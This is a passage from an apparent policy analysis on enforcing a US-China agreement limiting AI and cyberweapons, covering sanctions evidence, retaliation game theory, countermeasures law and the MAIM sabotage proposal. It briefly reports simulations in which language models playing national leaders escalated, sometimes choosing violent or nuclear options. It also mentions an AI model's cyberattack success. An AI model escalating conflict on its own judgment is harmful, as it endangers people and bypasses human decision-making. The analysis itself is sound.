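A state can publicly blame another without anyone's consent, but this has little effect if others doubt the accuser. In the early 1980s, in what became known as the "Yellow Rain" affair, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts writes that the American failure to prove the charge led many friendly governments to doubt American evidence in later cases. He also suspects that some of them found it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing the accused. A great power can usually withstand blame alone, as Russia did for years over its 9M729 missile.

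### How often economic sanctions succeed

Trade and financial sanctions do more damage, and researchers have tried to measure how often they change a government's policy. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) judged sanctions successful in about a third of 174 case studies. Their 1990 edition reported a similar rate, with 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914.

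The study scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. This included a "somewhat successful" result (3) to which sanctions made a "modest contribution" (3), but excluded a complete success (4) to which they made only a minor contribution (2).

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted only five, or 4 percent of all 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target had conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them had come first, and nothing else explained the concession better. Of the other 35 cases, he found that force had decided 18, that eight showed no evidence of the target making the concessions demanded, that six were not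 economic sanctions as he defined them, and that three were impossible to judge.

The two counts differ on Rhodesia. Britain and the UN imposed sanctions from 1965, and white minority rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer and colleagues counted this as a success for sanctions. Pape credited the guerrillas, who gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese weapons in the mid-1970s. By then, a decade of sanctions had had little effect on the economy.

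Some of Pape's other exclusions are more debatable. Britain and France abandoned their attack on Egypt in 1956 after the Soviet Union threatened both countries with nuclear attack and the United States put financial pressure on Britain. Pape credits the nuclear threat, but many historians give more weight to the run on the pound. If they are right, a sanction did change a major power's policy, although Britain was an ally that needed American money within weeks.

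Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, disputed the recount in an exchange that includes Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Hufbauer later wrote for Cato Unbound that success, like beauty, "is in the eye of the beholder". Pape's standard is more useful for the running case, because the designers need to know what sanctions can do when force is not an option.

But his count leaves out most of the cases in which a threat was enough. A government that expects sanctions to hurt more than a concession may give way before they begin, so the governments that end up sanctioned are the stubborn ones. Counting only imposed sanctions can therefore understate how well sanctions work.

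*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers threatened sanctions as well as imposed ones. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 never went beyond a threat and 845 led to sanctions. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 262 of the threat-only cases succeeded (46 percent), compared with 314 of the cases in which sanctions were imposed (37 percent).

The newest large dataset, the fourth release of the Global Sanctions Data Base, covers 1,547 cases up to the end of 2023. It omits sanctions that were only threatened, and it records success separately for each of the sanctioning government's aims, based mostly on that government's own announcements. Governments have a reason to describe their policies as successful, particularly when they want to end them.

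| Dataset | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 1990 edition | 115, from 1914 to 1990 | A score of at least 9 out of 16 | 34% |
| Pape's recount | The same 115 | The target conceded, and nothing explains it better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945 to 2005 | The target gave in at least partly; unknown outcomes count as failures | 27% |
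| Morgan and colleagues, broad | The 1,024 with known outcomes | The target gave in or the two sides settled | 56% |
| Yalcin and colleagues | 1,547 sanctions, 1950 to 2023 | The sender's stated aim was met, wholly or partly | About 40% for human rights, the most common aim; many cases continue |

The success rates of 4 and 56 percent differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Nearly half of Morgan and colleagues' cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape excludes because a government arguing over tariffs is not giving up a political or military goal. An arms-control breach is much closer to Pape's cases.

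None of these rates is a good forecast for sanctions between the United States and China, because senders tend to choose targets much smaller than themselves. In *Economic Sanctions*, a research review, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report that sanctions become more likely as the sender's economy grows relative to the target's. They add that sanctions work less well when the two sides expect further conflicts, and better when the issue matters less to the target. A secret programme to build cyberweapons against a long-term rival would probably be hard to stop with sanctions, because both states would expect further conflicts and the programme would matter a lot to the target.

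Sanctions may also take too long. About half of Morgan and colleagues' cases ended within a year, but the average length was 2.4 years, far longer than a hidden training run would take.

### Syria and Iran

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It gave up its declared stockpile, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2017, Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions over these attacks. In April 2021, after investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for attacks, the convention's members voted to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

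Losing a vote in The Hague meant little to a Syrian government fighting for survival. Broad Western sanctions did much more harm, but they did not make Bashar al-Assad disclose the rest of his chemical weapons programme. Rebels overthrew him in December 2024, and Western governments then began to relax the sanctions. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Sanctions Pulse H1 2025* (2025) treats this as evidence that sanctions can end once governments achieve their aims. By Pape's rules, Assad's fall would not count as a success for sanctions, because military force brought it about. Syria was poor and isolated, but one protector on the Security Council was enough to block UN sanctions.

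Iran had no such protection at first. An opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and from 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions with Russian and Chinese votes. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, credits financial sanctions with this result. That seems fair, although the deal came nine years after the first UN sanctions, the major powers acted together, and Iran kept part of its programme.

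The deal also included a way around the veto, known as snapback. Any remaining participant could report serious non-compliance to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran kept to the deal's limits for a time, then began to exceed them. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran's compliance fell as American pressure rose. Sanctions can win a concession only if the target believes that conceding will end them, and the American withdrawal gave Iran good reason to doubt that.

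Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback that August, and UN sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they refused to recognise them, so enforcement remained a problem. Rob Macaire, in an article listed on the Atlantic Council's *Global Sanctions Dashboard*, warned that snapback could derail a new deal.

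War followed in 2026, along with an American sanctions campaign called "Economic Fury", which the Trump administration described as the "financial equivalent" of bombing (Steptoe, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 1 June 2026). Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania policy institute, concludes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have so far not succeeded.

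Iran's economy is a small fraction of China's, and Iran has no veto and no nuclear weapons. It made its greatest concession when sanctions were broad and it was offered relief. A version of snapback for the United States and China would require each to vote in advance for sanctions on itself. Even if both did, most of the countries that had to enforce them would depend on trade with the accused state.

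### When the target is a large economy

Russia is the best recent test of sanctions on a great power. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western countries and their East Asian allies imposed what Yalcin and colleagues call the most comprehensive sanctions ever placed on a major economy. Using trade figures up to 2023, they estimate that Russia's trade with the countries imposing them fell by about 24 percent compared with its trade with other countries. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effects, and British and Japanese ones the smallest. No country in Africa, the Middle East, or Central or South America joined the sanctions.

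Russia found other buyers for its oil. China and India bought 26 percent of its crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 percent in early 2023, according to a study that Felbermayr and colleagues quote. Yalcin and colleagues find that trading with China, India and Turkey became cheaper for Russia, which ordinary trade diversion does not explain. They suggest this cheaper trade could offset Russia's losses or even leave it better off, though their estimates are relative and wartime trade data are unreliable.

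The sanctions did not make Russia withdraw, and few specialists had expected them to. Felbermayr and colleagues still defend such sanctions, arguing that they may discourage the next aggressor and that nobody will believe a government's threats if it never carries them out.

Sanctions also cost the countries that impose them. The cost is usually low because most targets are small. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* of 11 May (2026) reports that the United States temporarily lifted some of its restrictions on Russian oil when the Strait of Hormuz closed in March 2026. China's economy is several times larger than Russia's, and American companies and shoppers depend on it far more.

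### The promise of September 2015

The best evidence that the threat of sanctions can work between powerful states comes from China. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with stealing American companies' secrets, its first such charges against foreign officials. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks. By the end of August, with Xi Jinping due in Washington the next month, newspapers were reporting that Obama's administration had prepared sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 25 September Xi and Obama announced their promise on commercial cyber theft, and the United States never imposed the sanctions it had prepared.

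Intrusions then seemed to stay low. The US security company FireEye reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, put the fall at 90 percent in two years and said security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

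The timing complicates this account. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The company's analysts offered several explanations:

- Xi was bringing military hacking under central control.
- His campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state resources for private theft.
- Public reports, including FireEye's own in 2013, had exposed the hackers' methods.
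- The American charges and the threat of sanctions may have made Beijing reconsider.

The decline began before the threat of sanctions, so the threat cannot explain how it started. The threat may explain a later part of the decline, since SecurityWeek reports that FireEye saw an even sharper drop in the period before the summit. FireEye could count only what its own services and customers detected, so a switch to fewer and stealthier operations would have looked like restraint. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

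The improvement did not last. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a long campaign against technology companies and their customers, and American officials accused China of breaking the 2015 promise. By then the two countries were in a tariff war, so China had less to lose by antagonizing the United States.

The episode still shows that a threat of sanctions can influence a great power, since the threat probably secured the promise and some of the fall in hacking. But the demand was unusually easy to meet. China could continue to spy on governments and armies, and it gave up only a kind of theft that its leaders may already have wanted to control. Xi also wanted a successful summit. A ban on releasing self-spreading worms might be similarly easy to accept, but a demand that China abandon a weapon its military was counting on would be harder.

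### Chips one way, rare earths the other

Export controls on advanced chips look like the strongest economic weapon the United States has. A president can impose them without a UN vote, but needs help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which produce chips or the machines and materials used to make them. American chip companies lose sales under the controls and lobby against them. Industry pressure led to the repeal of one set of controls, the AI diffusion rule, according to *Between Power and Promise*, from the University of California institute IGCC.

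Chip controls have another weakness as a penalty for breaking an agreement. The United States has restricted China's access to chips since October 2022 to preserve its own lead, and Dodge and Hochberg want to extend that policy. If the United States would deny China the chips whether or not it complied, the denial gives China no reason to comply. To use chip controls as a penalty, the United States would have to sell China some chips while China kept the agreement and stop if it cheated. Those sales would also add to the computing power that inspectors had to track.

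China can respond in kind. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car factories stopped work within weeks. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. Both sides eased these measures that summer. In October China announced much wider controls, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October the two leaders agreed to suspend the newest measures for a year.

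The episode shows that each country can quickly hurt the other's industry, and that both may then prefer to stop. But neither government was punishing a broken arms agreement, so the episode leaves open whether such measures would deter cheating.

The invented payoffs used earlier show how retaliation makes a threat of sanctions less believable. Suppose China is a tempted state and cheats while the United States complies, so that China gets 5 and the United States 0. American sanctions then take 3 from China and 1 from the United States, and Chinese countersanctions take 3 from the United States and 1 from China. China ends with 1 and the United States with −4. If China were sure this would happen, it would comply and get 3 from mutual restraint. But once China has cheated, the United States can stay at 0 by doing nothing. It has reason to act only if it values its reputation for carrying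 out threats at more than 4, and China may doubt that it does. If the United States sanctioned a small country that could not retaliate, it would lose only 1.

In principle, a sanction is a penalty for a state's conduct, while retaliation is the injured state's own response. The two are easy to tell apart when the Security Council or a large group of uninjured countries imposes the penalty. But the Security Council cannot sanction the United States or China, because each has a veto, and if one injured the other, the injured government would have to organise the group of countries itself. If it cut off chips or rare earths on its own, the measure would be both a sanction and retaliation, and the other side would probably treat it as an attack on its economy and respond accordingly.

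Allies could preserve some of the distinction by acting on an independent finding. In Morgan and colleagues' data, sanctions imposed by several countries succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those imposed by one. But China could pressure each ally separately. It often does this through informal boycotts, which the Global Sanctions Data Base does not record.

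## Retaliation as the penalty

If one state breaks the agreement, the injured state can respond by no longer complying either. This penalty is simpler than sanctions because it needs no vote and no allies. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. Either side can end that cooperation at any time. If both value it enough, the fear of losing it can deter them from cheating, and the agreement is then self-enforcing.

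### When fear of losing the agreement is enough

Robert Axelrod tested a version of this idea and described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited researchers to submit programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other repeatedly, with the tempted state's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). Tit for Tat, which cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move, won both of his tournaments. It never outscored an opponent within a match, but it cooperated so often that it had the highest overall score.

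A tempted state that meets its rival only once will cheat. Suppose instead that the two meet every year, and that each gives next year's payoff a weight of d compared with this year's. The weight is lower if a government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. If inspectors catch cheating with probability p in the year it happens, and the agreement then ends for good, the state has to compare two amounts:

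- Cheating gains it T − R this year.
- Losing the agreement costs it R − P in every later year. With the weights d, d² and so on, this adds up to d(R − P) / (1 − d).

The second amount matters only if inspectors catch the cheating, so the state should comply when:

p ≥ (T − R)(1 − d) / [d(R − P)]

With d at 0.9, a state gains 2 by cheating and loses 18 if the agreement ends, so an 11 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The required chance changes a great deal with the other numbers.

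| Change to the example | Detection needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Mutual restraint is worth 4 instead of 3 | 4% |
| The agreement resumes after five years | 27% |
| The agreement resumes after two years | 58% |
| Next year counts half as much as this year | 100% |
| Cheating is worth 21 instead of 5 | 100% |

If cheating is worth more than 21, a state gains from it even when detection is certain, so no inspection can deter it. The threat of ending an agreement therefore suits weapons that give only a modest or temporary advantage. Stolen passwords lose their value once the victim changes them, but a weapon that gave one state a permanent lead could be worth more than decades of cooperation.

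A lasting advantage from cheating also weakens the penalty. In the formula, a cheater gets 1 a year once the agreement ends and the contest resumes. If its head start raised that to 2, inspectors would have to catch 22 percent of cheating instead of 11. At 3, the cheater would lose nothing when the agreement ended.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this problem with nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to hit back, D the damage to the attacker if it fails, and I the loss from attacking whether or not it succeeds. Attacking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than [I + (1 − π)D] / π. If I is 1 and D is 100, victory must be worth more than 910 when π is 10 percent, but only more than 102 when π is 50 percent. The paper assumes that the first state to control an AI with general human-level abilities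 would dominate its rival in every domain, leaving the rival unable to threaten retaliation. A cyberweapon is unlikely to give its owner that much power over a country with nuclear forces.

Whether an agreement can last also depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. Gan considers two countries that pause AI development at the same level, so that a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If a six-month lead is decisive, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs what either country would gain from the agreement. If a lead must reach 12 months, the agreement can last for about the first year of the pause.

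Governments can strengthen the penalty by making the agreement more valuable, as the second row of the table shows. In Gan's main example, a verified commitment to matching safety research extends the period in which cooperation is possible from 18.9 to 25.5 months. In the running case, the United States and China could warn each other about serious software flaws for as long as the agreement lasted. A state that cheated would risk losing those warnings.

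### A ladder of responses

Ending the agreement after every breach would be too harsh, because some breaches will be small and some accusations will be wrong. Under a strategy such as Tit for Tat, one false accusation can set off a long exchange of retaliation. The two governments could agree in advance on milder responses to try first.

| Response | In the running case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
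| Demand an explanation | Ask about a suspicious site or attack | Gives a cheater time |
| Add inspections | Make extra visits for a fixed period | The accused state has to agree |
| Suspend matching duties | Stop declaring training runs or admitting inspectors | Both sides know less |
| Withdraw | Leave after giving notice | The agreement is hard to rebuild |
| Resume development | Build the systems the agreement banned | Slow, and possibly dangerous for both |
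| Disrupt the offending project | Sabotage a hidden data centre | May fail, or provoke a reply |
| Strike back | Attack other targets | Could start a war |

Extra inspections can repair an agreement as well as punish a breach. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could regain trust by temporarily accepting more transparency, if the breach has not given it too great an advantage. However, a state that hid one data centre might have hidden others, so the extra inspections would have to cover more than the site in dispute.

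Suspension is useful because a government can reverse it, but under the formula a short one may not deter cheating. In the example, if the agreement always resumed after one year, even certain detection would not deter a cheater, who would gain 2 and lose only 1.8. A suspension that lasts until the cheater has corrected the breach and accepted new checks would deter cheating better than one with a fixed end date.

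### What the law permits

A state can always respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or cancelling a summit, even without proof of a breach.

An injured state can retaliate under the law of countermeasures, which the International Law Commission set out in its 2001 articles. A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that becomes lawful because it responds to another state's illegal act. For example, a state might stop honouring a trade commitment until its rival opened a hidden data centre to inspectors. The purpose must be to make the other state comply, so the measure must end when that state does. It must also be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. Normally the injured state must first ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

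Countermeasures must not involve the use of force. Briefly disrupting a data centre's network might qualify as a countermeasure, but wrecking its equipment would be hard to defend as reversible, and bombing the centre would plainly be force. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, but an undeclared training run is not an armed attack.

International law allows a state to take countermeasures only against the state responsible, so a government that retaliates against the wrong country breaks the law itself. Governments also disagree about how these rules apply online. UN talks on cyber norms collapsed in 2017 after Cuba, reportedly with Russian and Chinese support, objected to language on countermeasures and self-defence.

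Treaty law deals separately with ending the agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty lets the other party suspend or terminate it, in whole or in part. China has joined the convention; the United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency, and the INF Treaty required six months for withdrawal. A laboratory could finish a hidden training run in that time. The treaty in the running case should therefore let a state suspend specific duties within days of a finding, but require longer notice before a state withdraws.

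### Would the injured state really resume?

The formula assumes that the injured state will carry out its threat. According to Gan, restarting AI development is worthwhile for that state if what it expects to recover exceeds the extra cost and the extra risk of catastrophe combined. In his example, the state has a 60 percent chance of surviving the renewed race and would win back control worth 2, so it expects to recover 1.2. This exceeds the combined 0.8 from development costs (0.6) and added risk (0.2), so the threat is credible.

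The result depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent if both states race and 20 percent if only one does. If the chance with both racing rose above about 53 percent and nothing else changed, the injured state would do better to stay paused. The same danger that makes two states want an agreement can therefore make them unwilling to enforce it.

Resuming also takes time, because engineers who have moved to other work must return and the state may need new data or chips. But Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement relying only on verification leaves both countries with large amounts of unrestricted compute. If the agreement collapsed, both could immediately use those chips for the work it had forbidden, and the resulting race might be faster and more dangerous than the one it had prevented.

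The cheater may even want the agreement to collapse. A state in the leader's position prefers open competition (4) to mutual restraint (3), so it might cheat openly to provoke its rival into withdrawing, then blame the rival for the collapse.

In the running case, the threat to copy the cheater is weaker for some breaches than for others. If China hid a training run, the United States could stop declaring its own. China would then lose its warning of new American models, which might matter to a country that believed it was behind. If China released a self-spreading worm, however, the United States would gain little from releasing one too. It could not recall the worm, which might reach American companies and allies, so Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that it would retaliate this way. A ban on releasing worms therefore depends mostly on each state's own fear of them and on other kinds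 of retaliation.

### Hacking back

A government that wants a penalty stronger than copying the breach but short of war may retaliate with a cyberattack. Such an attack can be quick and precise, and sometimes it causes no deaths. But it is an awkward penalty because the public, and sometimes even the target, cannot tell that it has happened. In December 2014 the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, and President Obama promised a proportional response. A few days later, North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours. The United States never said whether it was responsible, so other governments could not tell what the penalty for hacking an American company had been.

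A government that uses an exploit as punishment may reveal the flaw it relies on and lose the exploit for espionage or war. Announcing the capability beforehand, as a government might announce a new missile, would help the target fix the flaw. Attackers also often work through machines belonging to innocent people, so a hasty counterattack could shut down a server in a third country or a hospital computer that the attackers had taken over.

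Researchers have found little evidence that cyber operations work well as threats. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Valeriano, Jensen and Maness studied operations between rival states since 2000 and found that few won concessions. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Kostyuk and Zhukov examined cyberattacks during the fighting in Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 and found that they did not noticeably change how either side behaved on the battlefield.

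Cyber operations have also rarely led to wider wars. In survey experiments, Kreps and Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Cyber operations may even help leaders avoid escalation. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes, and US Cyber Command reportedly attacked a database that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Iran did not openly retaliate for the cyberattack. But three months later, according to Washington, Iran attacked Saudi oil plants with drones and missiles, so the operation did little to deter it.

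Sabotage can also make its target more determined. In April 2021 an attack widely attributed to Israel cut power at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a higher level than it had reached before.

This evidence comes from a period when most operations were limited, and governments have disclosed only some of them. It may not apply to AI systems that can attack many networks at once. Governments may also take advice from software on how to respond. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations from 2024 in which language models played national leaders. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results. The scenarios were artificial, but the results are a reason to leave decisions about retaliation to people.

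Deterrence is also hard to measure because "it succeeds when nothing happens", as a passage quoted by Fujimoto and Benz puts it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. The threat of retaliation may have prevented such an attack, but it may also be that no capable state has wanted to attack the grid in peacetime.

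### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the most ambitious plan for using retaliation to control AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, without waiting for an attack or even a finished weapon.

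As in the Manhattan Trap, a rival has reason to act before a superintelligence project succeeds, because its own survival is at risk whether the state building the system loses control of it or keeps control and dominates everyone else. Large AI projects are also easy to damage, because they depend on huge data centres, scarce chips and poorly protected companies. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this mutual vulnerability already exists and needs no treaty, though both sides have to recognise it.

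The proposed responses escalate from spying on the project to secretly interfering with it, then to openly attacking its computers or power supply. Physical attacks on data centres would be a last resort before a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are probably unnecessary, and want governments to improve their cyber capabilities to avoid needing them.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the arrangement to stay stable on its own. They say each side should make clear which projects it would attack and how it would escalate. Both should also build data centres far from cities, keep chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, and avoid fortifying their largest sites. The last idea comes from the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences so that neither superpower could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. Hendrycks and colleagues also support inspections,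 perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying, but they doubt that a treaty could work without the threat of force.

The obvious difficulty is deciding when to attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates against a launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else. AI improves in many small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a careful state could keep each step too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is at least one clear line, a large group of AI systems developing their successors without human help. They add that vague threats can also deter, and that early, limited sabotage would show a rival where the line was.

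MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes very late. MIRI, a California research institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, thinks a project might move from automated research to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that stage to take months or years. MIRI would rather draw the line at the chip factories or large data centres that such research requires, which outsiders can see more easily. The running case's compute threshold is an early line of this kind, though crossing it creates only a duty to declare.

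Rivals may also fail to notice a dangerous project, or attack a harmless one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. A government watching only chips and buildings might miss the next such advance, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence. If each side feared that the other was about to attack its data centres, both would have a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create this fear, and that MAIM's inspections and warnings would reduce it. That is a fair reply, but MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, and under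 MAIM it is supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening sabotage.

Even a well-timed attack might achieve only a delay. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to sabotage Iran's enrichment programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from one. In the exercises MIRI describes, each side secretly sabotaged the other and both continued more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay would still be worthwhile, because a state that had to protect its project would have less money for research.

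GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the Zero Energy network suggests that cyber sabotage may be more practical than critics assumed in 2025, though that network had no active defenders. AI is also helping defenders find and fix flaws, so the attackers' advantage may not last.

An attack on a data centre might provoke the war that MAIM is meant to prevent. In 2018 the Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney ask whether China would run that risk to stop an AI project. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, warn that a government could be more willing to attack with hackers or conventional weapons because such an attack may seem less likely than a nuclear strike to bring full-scale retaliation.

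In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that trying would turn every ambiguous report into a possible reason for war. He would rather both governments promised not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their own networks and societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also treats resilience as central to deterrence.

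Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because MAIM stops a project before it succeeds. The attacker therefore does not have to survive a first strike, and the sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it. But this reply conflicts with their claim that early sabotage would warn a rival it had crossed a line, since a rival that mistakes the damage for a software fault receives no warning. They also compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Since they wrote, that campaign has led to a war and has not made Iran give up the programme, so the comparison now supports their critics more than it supports them.

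Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to operate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks China is 60 percent likely to delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and the United States is then 60 percent likely to back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are personal judgments, but they show why a government should be reluctant to rely on MAIM alone, since a threat can be fairly likely to work at each step and still probably fail overall.

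### Banning the tool that deters

MAIM depends heavily on cyberattacks, so an agreement against cyberweapons could weaken it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missile attacks, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. A treaty that banned cyber sabotage would have a similar effect if states obeyed it, because a government that discovered a hidden project would have few options between diplomatic protest and military attack.

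The treaty in the running case is narrow enough to avoid most of this problem. It bans systems that spread by themselves or attack without human authorisation, but human operators may still break into a particular network, so they could disrupt a hidden data centre as long as they did not use a worm. Stuxnet would have been a breach because it spread by itself, and it reached computers far from its target. A broader treaty against all cyberattacks would protect hospitals and power stations better, but its supporters would have to say what should replace sabotage as a response to cheating.

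Stronger defences create a similar conflict. If both countries protected their power grids, each would have less to fear from being cheated, but protecting their largest AI data centres equally well would also protect any forbidden project inside. Governments could sensibly harden the grids first, but they are unlikely to leave their most valuable laboratories open to foreign hackers for the sake of stability, and companies have their own reasons to keep thieves out.

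### Is retaliation the only penalty?

The claim that retaliation is the penalty for a violation is largely correct when the United States or China deliberately breaks the agreement and the harm falls mainly on the other. Neither can outvote the other in the Security Council or force it into court, and allies may decide not to risk their trade over the dispute, so the injured government has to impose the penalty itself.

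The claim that retaliation is the only penalty is less useful than it sounds, though, because retaliation covers so many acts. It includes missile strikes and hacking, but also withholding something the cheater wants, which worked in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Other penalties are available when the government isn't responsible for the breach. If an American company hid a training run from both the American and Chinese governments, American courts could fine it and imprison its managers. Each state could promise in the agreement to pass a law allowing these penalties, and to show the other that it had prosecuted violators. Prosecution could deal with a private breach before the other state felt obliged to retaliate, but it would not stop a government that ordered the cheating.

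A self-spreading worm would also injure more than one state. NotPetya did damage in over 60 countries, any of which could have demanded compensation or restricted trade with Russia. If a similar worm came from China or the United States, many governments would have their own losses to respond to, and they could act without a Security Council vote. They might still decide that confronting a great power would do them more harm than good. But a government planning to release a worm would have to consider how all of them might respond, whereas a government hiding a training run would mainly have to worry about one other government's response.
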